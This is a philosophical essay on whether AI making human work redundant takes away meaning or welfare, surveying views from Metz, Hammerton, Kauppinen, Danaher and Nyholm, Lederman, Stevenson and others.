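One of Metz's examples is an academic who volunteers to be head of department. He takes on tedious administration and meetings so that his colleagues can do more valuable things. His life might have been even more meaningful if he had refused, but Metz thinks the sacrifice gives it a decent share of meaning while depriving him of objective goods. In *The Meaningful and the Worthwhile*, Metz (2012) adds the example of nurses who put up with stench and distress so that others suffer less.

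The obvious reply is that the head of department has exchanged some objective goods for another, perhaps virtue. Metz finds this an unnatural description. He also thinks it cannot work for the passenger who gives up her place in a lifeboat, because her death ends her chances of flourishing. He concludes more generally that welfare of any kind is a reason to go on living, but meaning can also be worth dying for.

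The lifeboat is the strongest of these cases, though critics can still say that acting well is itself good for the passenger, even if it is the last thing she does. Metz originally used the case for a different purpose. In the 2012 article, it served to distinguish a meaningful life from a worthwhile one, meaning a life worth living, and he refused to define a worthwhile life as one with enough welfare. *The Worthwhileness of Meaningful Lives* (2020) defends the opposite view, that a meaningful life must be worthwhile, partly by distinguishing a meaningful life from one that merely has some meaning.

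Van Gogh's case involves no sacrifice for others. His paintings won wide admiration only after his death, and Metz thinks this made his life more meaningful, though it did nothing to make his torment more worth living through. Kershnar asks when the life is supposed to have gained this meaning, since the admiration had not happened before Van Gogh died and he no longer existed afterwards. Metz's argument doesn't depend on Van Gogh, because the ditch-digger can see the flood recede while he is still alive.

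### What the theory implies for contented humanity

Metz does not discuss contented humanity in these works, so applying his theory to it is a matter of inference.

If AI systems discover new laws of physics, people can still study and understand them, and so direct their reason at something fundamental. But Metz and Landau agree that studying a discovery does not give a life *great* meaning, because that requires making an advance. Landau imagines a second Einstein who works just as hard on relativity as the real one, but another scientist makes the discovery two days before him. He thinks we would probably not consider this man's life highly meaningful. A physicist in contented humanity is in the same position if an AI already has the result.

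It matters whether the AI has actually done the work. Metz's remarks about the inventor and her rival suggest that a researcher who finds a cure keeps her credit even if an AI could have found it too. She would get much less credit for asking an AI to find it, since Metz thinks that using a "result machine", a device that brings about whatever result one wants, adds little or no meaning to a life.

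Metz gives some support to the idea that a doctor could insist on doing the work herself. He describes a talented couple who calculate that their work will produce slightly more excellence overall if the wife stays at home and supports her husband's career. He thinks her life would have more meaning if she pursued her own career, but he stipulates that the loss of excellence would be marginal. If a doctor turned away a much better machine in order to exercise her own talents, her patients would lose a good deal more.

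AI is less of a threat to love, because a father can still come to know his daughter's character, support her and take pride in what she does, and Metz's account of love does not require him to be better at this than a machine.

Redundancy most affects doing good. If AI has already built reliable flood defences, a man who digs a ditch will not protect anyone and is not likely to. If he knows about the defences, he also cannot really intend to. His digging then has none of the three things that could have made it meaningful as a way of helping.

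The same is true of most of the cases that Metz uses to separate meaning from welfare. The passenger can give up her seat only because there are too few seats, and the head of department can spare his colleagues only if somebody has to attend the meetings. Nurses can take on other people's distress only while there are patients who need them. In contented humanity, AI would have supplied the seats and taken over the meetings and much of the nursing. This is again an inference that Metz does not draw. Van Gogh is the exception, since people could still come to admire a neglected painter after his death.

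None of this weakens the cases as thought experiments, because a sacrifice can show that meaning differs from welfare even if nobody ever has occasion to make it. But it does suggest that the meaning that comes from giving up one's own welfare for others would largely disappear, while love and understanding would remain. Love and understanding are also typical items on an objective list, so it is hard to tell the meaning they provide from welfare. Metz's theory therefore supports the claim that people could lose meaning without losing welfare, and does so better than Wolf's. This does not mean that anyone should want the old conditions back. Metz himself holds that people should not, for the sake of meaning, bring about something bad so that good can come of it, which would rule out creating a shortage of lifeboats to give people a chance to sacrifice themselves.

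## The case that meaning is only a part of welfare

Metz's sources of meaning overlap so much with the items on an objective list that some philosophers suspect people who talk about meaning are talking about welfare, or a part of it, under another name. If they are right, premise 2 of the argument (that meaning is not part of welfare) is false.

### The deflationary challenge

Hammerton calls this suspicion the deflationary challenge. It starts from a comparison Ben Bradley drew in a 2015 book on well-being. Some philosophers say a life is meaningful if the person enjoys it or gets what she most wants, and Bradley replies that subjective theories of welfare already cover this. Wolf says meaning requires engagement with worthwhile things, a view Bradley finds very similar to hybrid theories of welfare. Others stress achievement, which many philosophers already count as an important part of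 welfare.

Hammerton finds further parallels between theories of meaning and theories of welfare. Philosophers have proposed pleasure, satisfied desire, life satisfaction and the fulfilment of one's values both as sources of meaning and as what welfare consists in. Objectivists about meaning and objectivists about welfare both list knowledge, love, beauty, moral excellence, achievement and creativity. Even the apparent exceptions have counterparts. For example, some philosophers hold that a life is meaningful in proportion to the good it brings about in the world. Bringing about good is a worthwhile achievement, and some theories tie welfare to worthwhile achievement.

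It would be surprising for theories of meaning and theories of welfare to coincide like this if they were about different things, so the simplest explanation is that they are about the same thing. Most philosophers also agree that meaning is worth having in one's own life for its own sake, and they describe the ingredients of welfare in the same way. By contrast, a moral theory that lists truth, beauty and virtue normally implies that these are worth having in the world, whoever's life they are in, which distinguishes it from a theory of welfare with the same list.

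This is an argument from the best explanation, so a better explanation would defeat it. Two different values can have the same sources, as health and mood both benefit from exercise. But anyone who makes this reply has to say what the second value is, and Kershnar doubts that Metz can. Kershnar finds it hard to see what sort of thing meaning is if it is neither intrinsic value nor one of the goods on an objective list. Metz could call it a loose family of related things, but then he could not explain why anyone should value it. If meaning is one of the familiar goods, Metz's theory has to compete with existing theories of those goods.

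Kershnar also asks how we would weigh meaning against anything else. Philosophers know roughly how to build a thought experiment that weighs knowledge against pleasure, but they know much less about how to do the same for knowledge and meaning. Metz doubts that any firm principles exist for this. As a rule of thumb, he recommends a balance of subjective welfare, objective welfare and meaning, which assumes that we can tell objective welfare and meaning apart.

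### Meaning as a means, and meaning as reasons

Woodard similarly thinks it is hard to show that meaning is both a final value and different from all the others. Meaning has a lower limit, meaninglessness, which sets it apart from welfare and justice but makes it resemble mere mattering. Both good and bad things matter, and the least a thing can matter is not at all. Mattering is not a final value, because things matter only to the extent that they have some other value or disvalue.

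Metz, Stephen Campbell and Sven Nyholm respond by allowing negative meaning. Metz thinks that blowing up the Sphinx for fun makes a life worse in terms of meaning, whereas oversleeping makes no difference to its meaning. Meaning then works like other final values, but it is harder to see what it adds to them. Moral, aesthetic and epistemic value already seem to explain why it is bad to blow up the Sphinx or burn science books. Showing that no single familiar value explains all our judgments about meaning does not show that meaning is a separate value, because people who call a life meaningful may sometimes be talking about its welfare and sometimes about its moral goodness.

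Woodard suggests that meaning is valuable only for what it leads to. People are more likely to find an activity meaningful if it is meaningful, just as they are more likely to find a joke funny if it is funny. Finding an activity meaningful keeps people motivated and can make difficult work satisfying.

Woodard tests whether meaning has final value by comparing two torturers who commit the same acts with the same effects. Eugene does whatever his superiors tell him. Frederick tortures only because it contributes to his long-standing project of researching and practising the methods of the Spanish Inquisition. Woodard assumes that Frederick's torturing is more meaningful because it is complex and challenging and takes planning. If meaning had final value, this extra meaning should count at least slightly in favour of Frederick's torturing, and Woodard finds it hard to believe that it does.

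Wolf could deny that Frederick's project has any meaning, because it is not worthwhile. Woodard replies that if only activities that are good in other ways can have meaning, it is hard to see how meaning differs from virtue or welfare. This reply is not decisive, because Woodard himself accepts that virtue might be a distinct value even if it consists in the right attitude to other goods. A defender of Wolf can try to say something similar about meaning.

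If Woodard is right, redundancy does no harm in itself. People in contented humanity who are motivated and find their lives meaningful already have the benefits that make meaning worth having. Redundancy would harm them if, after a few generations with nothing that needed doing, they stopped finding their lives meaningful.

Višak (2017) proposes in *Understanding "Meaning of life" in terms of reasons for action* that when people talk about meaning in life, they are talking about reasons for action. If so, saying that AI has made a researcher's life less meaningful might mean that she now has less reason to do research. That may well be true, but having less reason to do something is not always a loss, as when a patient recovers and has less reason to take her medicine.

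Reasons can also support the view that meaning is separate from welfare. *Meaningfulness and kinds of normative reasons* (2012) treats meaningfulness as a source of reasons that can conflict with a person's interests, and notes that we can prefer a meaningful course of action while recognising that it will greatly reduce overall well-being. Its example is Józef and Wiktoria Ulma, a Polish couple killed by German police for hiding Jews during the Second World War. A deflationist can agree that the Ulmas had excellent reasons, but will say that these were moral reasons, or that the couple gained in one part of their welfare while losing nearly all the rest.

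### Three attempts to separate meaning from welfare

Hammerton examines four ways of defending meaning against the challenge. Three of them depend on finding something that one value has and the other lacks.

Aaron Smuts argues that pleasure and other subjective goods make up welfare, while achievement, authenticity and other objective goods make up meaning. In reply to Nozick's experience machine, several hedonists have suggested that people may be right to refuse the machine even though they would be better off inside it, because they value things besides their own welfare. Smuts adds that these other things are what give a life meaning. His view fits contented humanity well, since people there could have every subjective good and still lack achievement.

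Hammerton objects with a case in which evil scientists kidnap you in your sleep and connect you to an experience machine without your noticing. For the rest of your life you have the same kinds of experiences you would have had anyway, while the people who love you never recover from your disappearance. The kidnappers seem to have made your life go worse for you. Smuts has to say that they made no difference to your welfare, which Hammerton finds implausible.

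A convinced hedonist will accept this result and explain our reaction by the wrong done to the victim and the grief of his family. But many people will still think the victim has lost something even if he has no family. We can learn less from the case about contented humanity, because the victim is wrong about nearly everything in his life, including whether his friends are real, while people in contented humanity have real friends and may know that nobody needs their work. One could think that deception on this scale reduces welfare but redundancy does not.

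Metz uses pleasure to distinguish welfare from meaning. Two solitary people might spend their lives on the sofa, eating junk food and watching reruns of 1990s sitcoms. If one enjoys the snacks and the melodrama slightly more, her life goes slightly better for her but is no more meaningful. Hammerton grants this for the sake of argument but agrees with Kershnar that meaning could still make up all of welfare other than pleasure.

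Metz also appeals to people who gain meaning by giving up their welfare, like the passenger who gives away her place in a lifeboat, and to events after a person's death. Hammerton answers that several major theories of welfare treat these as benefits too. Suppose a patriot wants her country to be independent more than she wants anything a longer life could bring. A desire theorist can say that dying for independence is best for her. An objective-list theorist who counts moral excellence as a good can say that she gains a great deal of it. The years she gives up may well have added more to her welfare, but they might also have added more meaning than her death did. Similarly, if Van Gogh wanted people to appreciate his paintings, their admiration after his death gave him something he wanted.

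If the patriot's death was best for her, as the desire theorist says, it is odd to call it a sacrifice. Hammerton uses the word loosely, to mean giving something up for the sake of other considerations. Kershnar's reply avoids the problem. He thinks that a pure sacrifice makes a person's life worse in every way, and that this is partly why we are grateful for it. But if it does make her life better in one way, the improvement may be a gain in virtue. An objective good can leave a person worse off overall, as when an officer dies in wartime because he is brave and caring.

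### Kauppinen: meaning as a component of welfare

The fourth defence accepts that meaning is part of welfare and tries to show that the concept is still worth having. Its main proponent, Kauppinen, starts his argument in *Meaningfulness and Time* with a choice the young doctor Ernesto Guevara faced. Guevara could have opened a lucrative practice in Buenos Aires, but he left to work among the poor, became a famous revolutionary and died violently in his thirties. Kauppinen imagines that he had stayed, lived comfortably to 45 and had more pleasure and more satisfied desires than in his actual life. Most theories of welfare imply that the imagined life would have been better for him. Kauppinen thinks Guevara's actual life may have been better for him, because it may have been more meaningful.

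Kauppinen defends this with pairs of invented lives. Maria, who has an alcoholic father and an ailing mother, takes night classes, gets a job as a laboratory assistant and eventually becomes a professor who makes important discoveries. James, a night janitor, sees two drug dealers shoot each other, takes their ten million dollars and spends the next decade enjoying Manhattan's nightlife. Kauppinen stipulates that their lives improve by the same amounts at the same times, and asks us to ignore any benefits to other people. He still thinks Maria's was the better life to have lived, because it was more meaningful. His opponents will suspect that we cannot really ignore the people Maria helped.

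For Kauppinen, a life is meaningful to the extent that it is fitting for the person to feel pride and fulfillment in it, and for others to admire it. According to *Meaningfulness and Time*, these reactions are fitting when her main projects aim at something objectively valuable, challenge her abilities and have good prospects of success. It also matters how easily others could replace her in those projects, and whether her earlier efforts help her later ones. *Meaning and Happiness* (Kauppinen 2014) adds that she need not feel fulfilled, since feeling fulfilled does not make fulfillment more fitting.

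Critics have asked Kauppinen whether this means that hunter-gatherers, who live from day to day, have less meaningful lives. He replies that a hunter can discover new techniques or negotiate alliances, but he accepts that people cannot reach the highest levels of meaning where tradition or oppression stops them from making the positive difference they are capable of. He was not writing about AI, but a machine that has already made that difference would seem to have a similar effect without oppressing anyone. Anyone in contented humanity could also be replaced, so his view implies a large loss of meaning there. Because Kauppinen counts meaning as part of welfare, people would have lost welfare too, even if greater pleasure made up for it.

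*Meaningfulness* (Kauppinen, 2015) distinguishes the view that meaning is good for everyone from the view that it is good only for people who meet some condition, such as wanting a meaningful life. If the second view is right, people who have stopped caring about meaning may lose no welfare by going without it.

The Philosophers' Magazine's *giving your life meaning* offers another version of the component view, which ties meaning to achieving one's aims. On this version, meaning makes a person better off, other things being equal, but is only one contributor to how well she fares. For example, someone who aims to do work that leads to a cure for Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal genetic disorder, fails if her work does not lead to one, while someone who aims to learn whatever she can about the disease can succeed without making any particular discovery. AI could make the first aim unachievable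 without affecting the second, so on this view the people of contented humanity could protect much of the meaning in their lives by choosing their aims carefully.

Hammerton objects that the concept of meaning adds nothing to such theories. Kauppinen ties meaning to worthwhile achievement and an appealing life story, but theorists of welfare had already discussed both without mentioning meaning. To be worth including, the concept would have to improve our theories of welfare or be important for some other reason. One of the journal's referees suggested that the concept could help identify which achievements contribute to welfare, and Hammerton thinks this idea has potential but needs developing.

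Hammerton has other reasons to doubt that meaning is important. Wolf associates meaning with the questions people ask on their deathbeds, such as whether their lives have had any point. Hammerton thinks we can answer these by appealing to welfare, because a life that contains love, truth and beauty has had a point. Kauppinen and Metz connect meaning with admiration, but perfectionists, who think welfare consists in developing human excellences, can also explain why we admire some lives more than others.

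This objection concerns whether the concept of meaning is useful, so Kauppinen could keep his view of contented humanity even if the objection succeeds. If meaning is a combination of achievement and narrative shape, people who lose that combination are worse off in that respect, whatever we call it.

### Hammerton's answer: the same goods, added up differently

Hammerton thinks the challenge can still be met. He accepts that meaning and welfare come from the same goods, but proposes that welfare depends on both the quantity and the balance of those goods, while meaning depends only on their quantity. The proposal requires that there be several final goods and that at least some of them be objective, so subjectivists will need a different answer.

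Suppose one woman becomes an exceptional moral leader but has little time for learning, art or love, while another does moderately well at all four. Even if the total quantity of goods is the same, the second life seems better for the person living it, as Hurka argues. Hammerton adds that a little imbalance hardly matters in a well-rounded life but does more harm in one that is already lopsided.

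Balance among different goods doesn't seem to matter for meaning. Most of the people philosophers cite as having led very meaningful lives, such as Einstein and Picasso, concentrated on one or a few goods. Leonardo da Vinci excelled in many fields, and we may admire him for it, but we don't think that made his life more meaningful than theirs.

Hammerton uses this to explain a disagreement about Charles Darwin. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought it obvious that Darwin should not have given up any of his short working day to keep his love of poetry alive. Darwin reportedly told a daughter that if he had his life again, he would read a few lines of poetry every day. Hammerton thinks Rashdall was right about meaning and Darwin was right about welfare.

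Hammerton gives no formula, but an invented one can illustrate the idea. Score a life for achievement, love and beauty. Let meaning be the total of the three scores. Let welfare be the same total minus a penalty for imbalance, which is the square of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, divided by 20:

- meaning = achievement + love + beauty
- welfare = meaning − (highest − lowest)² ÷ 20

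Squaring the gap makes each further step of imbalance cost more than the last.

Suppose a researcher does work that people need and neglects almost everything else. She scores 12 for achievement, 4 for love and 2 for beauty, so her life has a meaning of 18. The gap between her highest and lowest scores is 10, so the penalty is 10² ÷ 20 = 5 and her welfare is 13. Then AI makes her work redundant, and she spends her time with her family and learns the cello. Her scores are now 5, 6 and 6. Her life is slightly less meaningful, at 17, but the gap is only 1 and the penalty 0.05, so she is better off, with a welfare of 16.95.

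The result depends on the numbers. If her score for love had risen to 8 instead of 6, meaning would have risen to 19 and she would have gained in both respects. The formula also has the odd consequence that if the researcher had gained one more point of achievement in her old life and lost nothing else, her welfare would have fallen from 13 to 12.95. Hammerton takes no position on whether having more of one good and no less of any other can make a person worse off, and none of his examples requires that it can.

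His theory also explains why self-sacrifice seems to add more to meaning than to welfare. The patriot's death gives her a large amount of one or two goods, such as moral virtue, while a longer life would have given her a greater variety of goods.

Among the theories that accept the deflationist's list of shared goods, Hammerton's best supports the view that a contented humanity has lost meaning but no welfare, because it allows meaning to fall while total welfare stays the same or rises. But it also allows people to make up for lost meaning with enough of any other good that contributes to meaning, so redundancy need not cause a permanent loss of meaning.

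A deflationist may ask why a mere total of welfare goods should count as a separate value. Hammerton answers that people want to make a mark on the world, and that the quantity of goods in a life determines how large a mark it makes. This is plausible for Darwin, whose knowledge and achievements changed biology. It is much less plausible for contented humanity, which Hammerton does not discuss. A woman there might understand a great deal of physics, paint well and love her children, and still leave the world outside her family almost exactly as it would have been without her. She has plenty of meaning if it is the quantity of goods in her life, but little if it is the size of her mark. Hammerton's theory requires the two to go together, and they no longer do when people's contributions are redundant.

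### Matheson: meaning as an extra dimension

Matheson (2015), in *Fundamentality and Extradimensional Final Value*, offers another explanation of why meaning so often occurs alongside other goods. He takes seriously the common metaphor that a meaningless life is shallow. A box has depth only if it also has length and width, and its depth makes it larger than a flat rectangle of the same length and width. Similarly, Matheson thinks that a life can have meaning only if it also has some more familiar value, such as moral goodness, knowledge, beauty or pleasure, and that meaning always makes the life more valuable overall than it would be with the same amount of the familiar value alone.

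Matheson uses this idea to test Metz's theory, not to answer Bradley, but it would explain why the lists match. It also makes sense of people like Tolstoy, who know that their lives contain an extraordinary amount of knowledge or beauty and still wonder whether those lives have any meaning. Matheson thinks this is a reasonable question. A deflationist could reply that such people have begun to doubt whether knowledge and beauty are worth anything.

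The metaphor does not specify what the extra dimension is. Matheson's clearest example of such a value is novelty. The first proof of an interesting theorem seems more valuable than a later proof, even if both involve the same amount of knowledge. He does not claim that meaning is novelty. If it were, contented humanity would have lost most of it, because the machines would have made the discoveries first.

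### What each view says has been lost

The table is based on the assumption that redundancy takes away worthwhile achievement but leaves people feeling as good as before. Contented humanity has lost no welfare overall, so "welfare" in the table means a part of welfare whose loss other goods have made up for.

| View | What people have lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning is a part of welfare under another name, and welfare is pleasure | Neither | They have as much pleasure as before |
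| Meaning is a part of welfare under another name, and welfare is an objective list | Welfare | Achievement was on the list |
| Meaning has only instrumental value | Meaning | The loss does not matter if they keep the benefits |
| Subjective goods make up welfare and objective goods make up meaning | Meaning | Achievement is an objective good |
| Meaning is a distinct component of welfare | Both | Losing meaning is one way of losing welfare |
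| Meaning and welfare combine the same goods differently | Both | Better balance can restore total welfare without restoring meaning |
| Meaning is an extra dimension of value | Meaning, if it depends on achievement or novelty | Other goods can remain without it |

A deflationist can therefore still say that a contented humanity has lost something. An objective-list theorist who never uses the word "meaning" can regret the end of useful research as much as Wolf or Metz would, and will count it as a loss of welfare. She would need a further premise, such as hedonism, to conclude that nothing is missing.

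## The case that redundancy takes meaning away

People would lose something, whether meaning or a part of their welfare, only if premise 4 is right that redundancy removes their active engagement with worthwhile projects. Philosophers have defended this premise mainly by arguing that people cannot take credit for what machines achieve, or that people lose something good when nobody needs their help. How well these arguments work depends on how redundant people have become.

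### Three grades of redundancy

Suppose a dermatologist has to decide whether a mole is cancerous. AI could make her effort redundant to three different degrees.

1. *AI could do the task.* An app would judge the mole more accurately, but her clinic doesn't use it, and she makes the diagnosis.
2. *AI does the task.* The app judges the mole, and she passes the result on to the patient.
3. *The need itself has gone.* A vaccine has wiped out skin cancer, and nobody has to judge moles any more.

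The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a different distinction in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). Shallow redundancy means that paid human work is no longer needed. The dermatologist loses her job to the app and has to find something else to do. Deep redundancy undermines her other activities too, because machines offer a better way to get whatever she hoped to get from them. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, recounts Bostrom's example of raising children. If a robot would teach a child to read better than her parents could, and would never snap at her, then parents who love her may have to leave the teaching to the robot.

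Bostrom's distinction concerns how much of life redundancy covers, whereas the three grades describe what has happened to a single task. A mother who keeps the robot switched off is redundant only in the first grade, even though redundancy has spread well beyond paid work. In contented humanity, AI already runs the laboratories and nursing homes, so people's efforts there are redundant in at least the second grade. Efforts against a disease that AI has eliminated are redundant in the third.

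### The link between effort and result

Danaher (2017), in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?*, welcomes the end of paid work. He thinks people could find excellence, community and status in hobbies and voluntary activities if they did not have to earn a living. But he also sees a danger in the technology that would free them. Many theories of meaning require people to bring about something valuable in the world, and automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens. If machines make discoveries and relieve poverty, people lose much of the meaning they got from pursuing the true and the good, so Danaher turns to art and games.

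Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, work out this idea in detail for paid work. They judge how great an achievement is by four things:

- *The value of the output.* The more valuable the result, the greater the achievement, other things being equal. A neutral result can count if it displays some human excellence. A harmful one cannot, so a serial killer who reaches his target has achieved nothing in the relevant sense.
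- *The person's causal contribution.* This must be significant and not just lucky. A lottery winner helps to cause her own wealth by buying a ticket, but she does not achieve it.
- *The cost of her commitment.* Cost includes effort, time, attention and stress. A professional may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but she has paid for this with years of training.
- *Voluntariness.* Someone who gives away his fortune at gunpoint deserves less credit than someone who chooses to.

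Danaher and Nyholm weigh these factors together and do not require a high score on each. An opera can be an achievement even if Mozart composed it with little effort, and so can finishing a marathon at gunpoint.

Their own examples of automation include warehouse workers and drivers who follow an algorithm's instructions. The same conditions apply to the dermatologist's diagnosis:

| Condition | She judges the mole herself | The app judges it and she passes on the result |
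|---|---|---|
| Value of her output | A diagnosis that may save a life | A message that anyone could deliver |
| Causal contribution | Her trained judgment produces the diagnosis | The app produces it, whatever she knows |
| Cost | Years of training and close attention | Almost none |
| Voluntariness | She chose the profession | Much the same as before |

The patient may be better off than ever, but the dermatologist has lost an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap, in which something good happens and nobody deserves the praise. They compare it with the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody is to blame.

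In an interview with Big Think, Nyholm illustrates the gap with the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. An employee placed the stones for AlphaGo, but nobody regards him as the new champion. The employee, Aja Huang, was a strong amateur player and one of AlphaGo's main programmers. He deserves some credit for the win because he helped build the program, not because he placed the stones, which anyone could have done.

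Lee is a harder case for the theory. He retired in 2019, explaining that he would no longer be at the top even if he became the number one. Danaher and Nyholm open their article with his despair, but their four conditions do not account for it. If Lee had gone on beating human opponents, each win would have been as valuable as before and demanded as much of him, and he would still have caused it himself and played voluntarily. He lost his standing as the best player there is because a machine *could* play better. The conditions explain a loss when AI does the task, but they give much less reason to think that people lose anything when AI merely could do it. The one exception is that Danaher and Nyholm do not allow people to earn extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, as a dermatologist who refuses an accurate app may be doing.

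### Pointless striving

Tasioulas (2024), in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, does extend the worry to the first grade. He defines achievement as using our human powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end, and he thinks it is the core good of work apart from pay. If work were only a way of getting money, a universal basic income could make up for losing it. Tasioulas expects that AI will either take most jobs or, if governments hold it back to protect jobs, leave workers haunted by knowing that a machine could do their work just as well and much more efficiently. He compares these workers to people in the Soviet Union whose jobs existed only to keep them employed.

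The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet jobs were unnecessary, whereas a dermatologist in a clinic without the app still finds cancers, and her patients would suffer if she stopped working. Her work has a point for as long as the government bans the app, even if the ban is foolish. Tasioulas has a stronger argument where AI has actually taken over, because she can then no longer pursue the worthwhile end herself.

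In that situation, people may lose the chance to try as well as to succeed. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther argue that full automation creates "striving gaps", because people can no longer rationally intend to bring about the valuable results that work used to produce. The dermatologist can still study photographs of moles at home, but she cannot sensibly set out to save anyone by doing so. Metz's ditch-digger, who knows that AI has already built the flood defences, has the same problem.

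### Achievements gained elsewhere

In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) accepts the weak claim that automation will destroy some achievements. He distinguishes it from the strong claim that automation will leave people with fewer opportunities for achievement at work overall. The strong claim also assumes that automation will eliminate more of the tasks that allow for achievement than it creates. Danaher and Nyholm do not establish this, and Scripter regards it as a question for empirical research.

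Automation may spread achievement to more people. If an app lets a family doctor in rural West Virginia recognise cancers as reliably as a specialist in Boston, the specialist loses her advantage, but the family doctor can save patients who would otherwise have died. People may also swap one achievement for another. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over much difficult calculation, and that economists now spend that time building models, which is just as hard and more enjoyable.

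One objection is that good results can increase without any increase in achievement. Scripter imagines a healer who cures every illness with a touch. She does enormous good, but it takes her no effort, so it is hard to call it an achievement. If a company sold the same power to everyone, there would be much more healing but no additional achievement. Scripter concedes that such a technology might remove achievement from medicine, but he replies that AI will have a different effect, at least in the near and middle term, because diagnosis is only one step towards curing people and the rest of a doctor's work will remain difficult.

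This is a good reply for hospitals where doctors still have plenty to do, but it does not help in the case of contented humanity, where AI has also taken over the rest of the doctor's work. She cannot move from diagnosis to surgery if a machine is already doing the surgery better than she can.

Scripter also thinks that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe the warehouse workers. In his view, choosing a path between the shelves was never much of an achievement, and these workers mainly lose control over their own movements, under constant surveillance. He calls this an autonomy gap. People in contented humanity need not have one, since nobody makes them take orders from a scanner. They are as free as they could want to be, but nobody needs them to do anything with that freedom.

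### Discovery and service

Lederman grew up thinking of discoveries as among life's grand prizes, and he worries that AI will use them up. Nobody can be the first to see a place that someone else has already seen. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated to see Amundsen's flag.

But Lederman has come to think that being first does not matter in itself. Suppose we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. We would not think less of Fleming's life, because he relieved a great deal of human suffering and the alien did not. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, whether that is the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the solution to a practical problem.

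The example is less comforting about AI than it seems, because the alien never gave anyone on Earth penicillin, so people still needed Fleming to find it. An AI that discovered a drug would presumably make it available, and a human who rediscovered it would cure nobody. She would be more like Landau's second Einstein, who arrives at relativity two days late. On Lederman's account, she could still have the joy and the understanding, but she would lack the part of the discovery that we admire Fleming for.

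Lederman thinks that service is good in itself. By service he means work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, and he thinks doing it makes our own lives go well. He finds the idea in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which the manager of a robot factory promises a world without poverty or toil, and the company's engineer objects that "there was something good in service". If machines met all our important needs, this good would disappear. Lederman believes everyone should agree that this would be a loss, though he does not think it would make the world worse overall.

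Lederman says little about why service should differ from discovery. If penicillin matters because it cures people, someone might say that nursing matters because it makes patients comfortable, and that nothing is missing when a machine makes them just as comfortable. A defender could answer that a nurse has a relationship with her patient, and that helping him is part of that relationship, not merely a means to his comfort. This sounds right for nurses and teachers but is less convincing for bankers, whom Lederman also includes among those who serve.

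Lederman finds a much larger claim in the young Karl Marx's notebooks of 1844. On his reading, people who produce things to meet one another's needs come to recognise the other in themselves, and this recognition makes them fully self-conscious and so realises their human nature. If nobody needs what anyone else produces, the process cannot begin. On this view, people might be contented but could never become fully human.

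Marx's conclusion follows only if producing things for others is the only way to get this kind of recognition, and it is hard to see why friendship or raising a child could not also provide it. Lederman instead rejects the conclusion because he suspects that he and Marx have mistaken the values of their own professional culture for the fundamental values of human life. He also thinks it is narcissistic to lament the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. That criticism is fair when applied to anyone who wants the suffering back, but a retired nurse can be glad that nobody is ill and still be right that she has lost something.

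### If meaning is only what we do for others

*Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*, Stevenson's doctoral thesis from the University of Edinburgh, defends a theory on which redundancy is more damaging than on any other view discussed so far. On this theory, a life gains meaning to the extent that it promotes or protects the welfare of others, and is meaningless to the extent that it harms them or does nothing for them. The theory is asymmetric because a person's own welfare does not count towards the meaning of her life.

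Stevenson supports the theory with invented cases. Bozart, an unknown contemporary of Mozart, happens to compose the same music, note for note, but nobody hears it and all his scores burn. A scientist spends decades in the Arctic sending data home, unaware that a storm broke his transmitter on the first day. Stevenson thinks both lives are meaningless, however much talent and devotion went into them, and that the scientist would agree if he found out about the transmitter.

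Applying this to AI is a fairly direct inference. A researcher in contented humanity resembles the Arctic scientist, except that she can share her data, but other people already have it. Metz could credit her with understanding something fundamental, and Wolf might credit her for trying to excel. Stevenson has to say that her research adds no meaning to her life unless it makes somebody else better off. He also thinks that animals and even objects, such as COVID-19 vaccines, can have meaningful existences if they benefit others. It seems to follow that the machines in contented humanity would have more meaningful existences than most of the people.

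Still, Stevenson's theory does not imply that people would lose all meaning. He does not require that help be difficult, or that the person who receives it be in need. He is willing to say that Grumpy Cat, a pet whose sour expression amused millions of people online, had a meaningful life, so a woman who makes her friends laugh should have one too. And because effort is irrelevant, a doctor who cures thousands of people by pressing a button on an AI system gains as much meaning as if she had cured them by hand, although she has achieved very little by Danaher and Nyholm's standards. She loses this source of meaning only when the system stops waiting for her to press the button. (Stevenson also denies that a willing substitute cheapens a rescue, so an AI that merely could have helped takes nothing away from her.)

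Not everyone will share Stevenson's reactions to these cases, and he admits this about Bozart. The philosopher Ben Bramble describes a botanist who is shipwrecked alone on a desert island with all his equipment and is overjoyed to be free to study its exotic plants. The botanist no longer benefits anyone, yet Bramble is tempted to think that his life has become far more meaningful. Stevenson would call the botanist's life fulfilling and insist that fulfillment is a different value from meaning. But if Bramble is right, life can have a kind of meaning that does not depend on being useful, and the people of contented humanity have plenty of time to pursue it.

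### Which losses the arguments establish

Rüther's *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics*, published on the Blog of the APA, offers a way to analyze such claims. He says a "meaningfulness gap" arises when AI takes over tasks that give life meaning and people lose opportunities for meaning as a result. His test is a framework for analysis and does not supply the answers. Its four steps are to identify the task, specify the kind of value people lose with it, determine how far the loss extends, and assess how serious the loss is overall.

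The arguments from achievement and service are both about tasks that produce something other people want, such as a diagnosis or a cure. In the contented humanity scenario, AI has by definition taken over these tasks, but not necessarily every way of being good to someone. For example, AI could not easily take over Wolf's visits to her brother in hospital.

At the second step, Danaher and Nyholm show that the dermatologist no longer achieves a diagnosis when the app makes it. But they take the claim that achievement is a key part of a meaningful life from existing theories, and a subjectivist can reject it. Lederman mostly asserts that service is good in itself, while Stevenson argues from cases. Stevenson is also the only one who supports premise 2, that meaning is not part of welfare. Tasioulas and Lederman treat achievement and service as making people's own lives go better, so the losses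 they describe are also losses of welfare.

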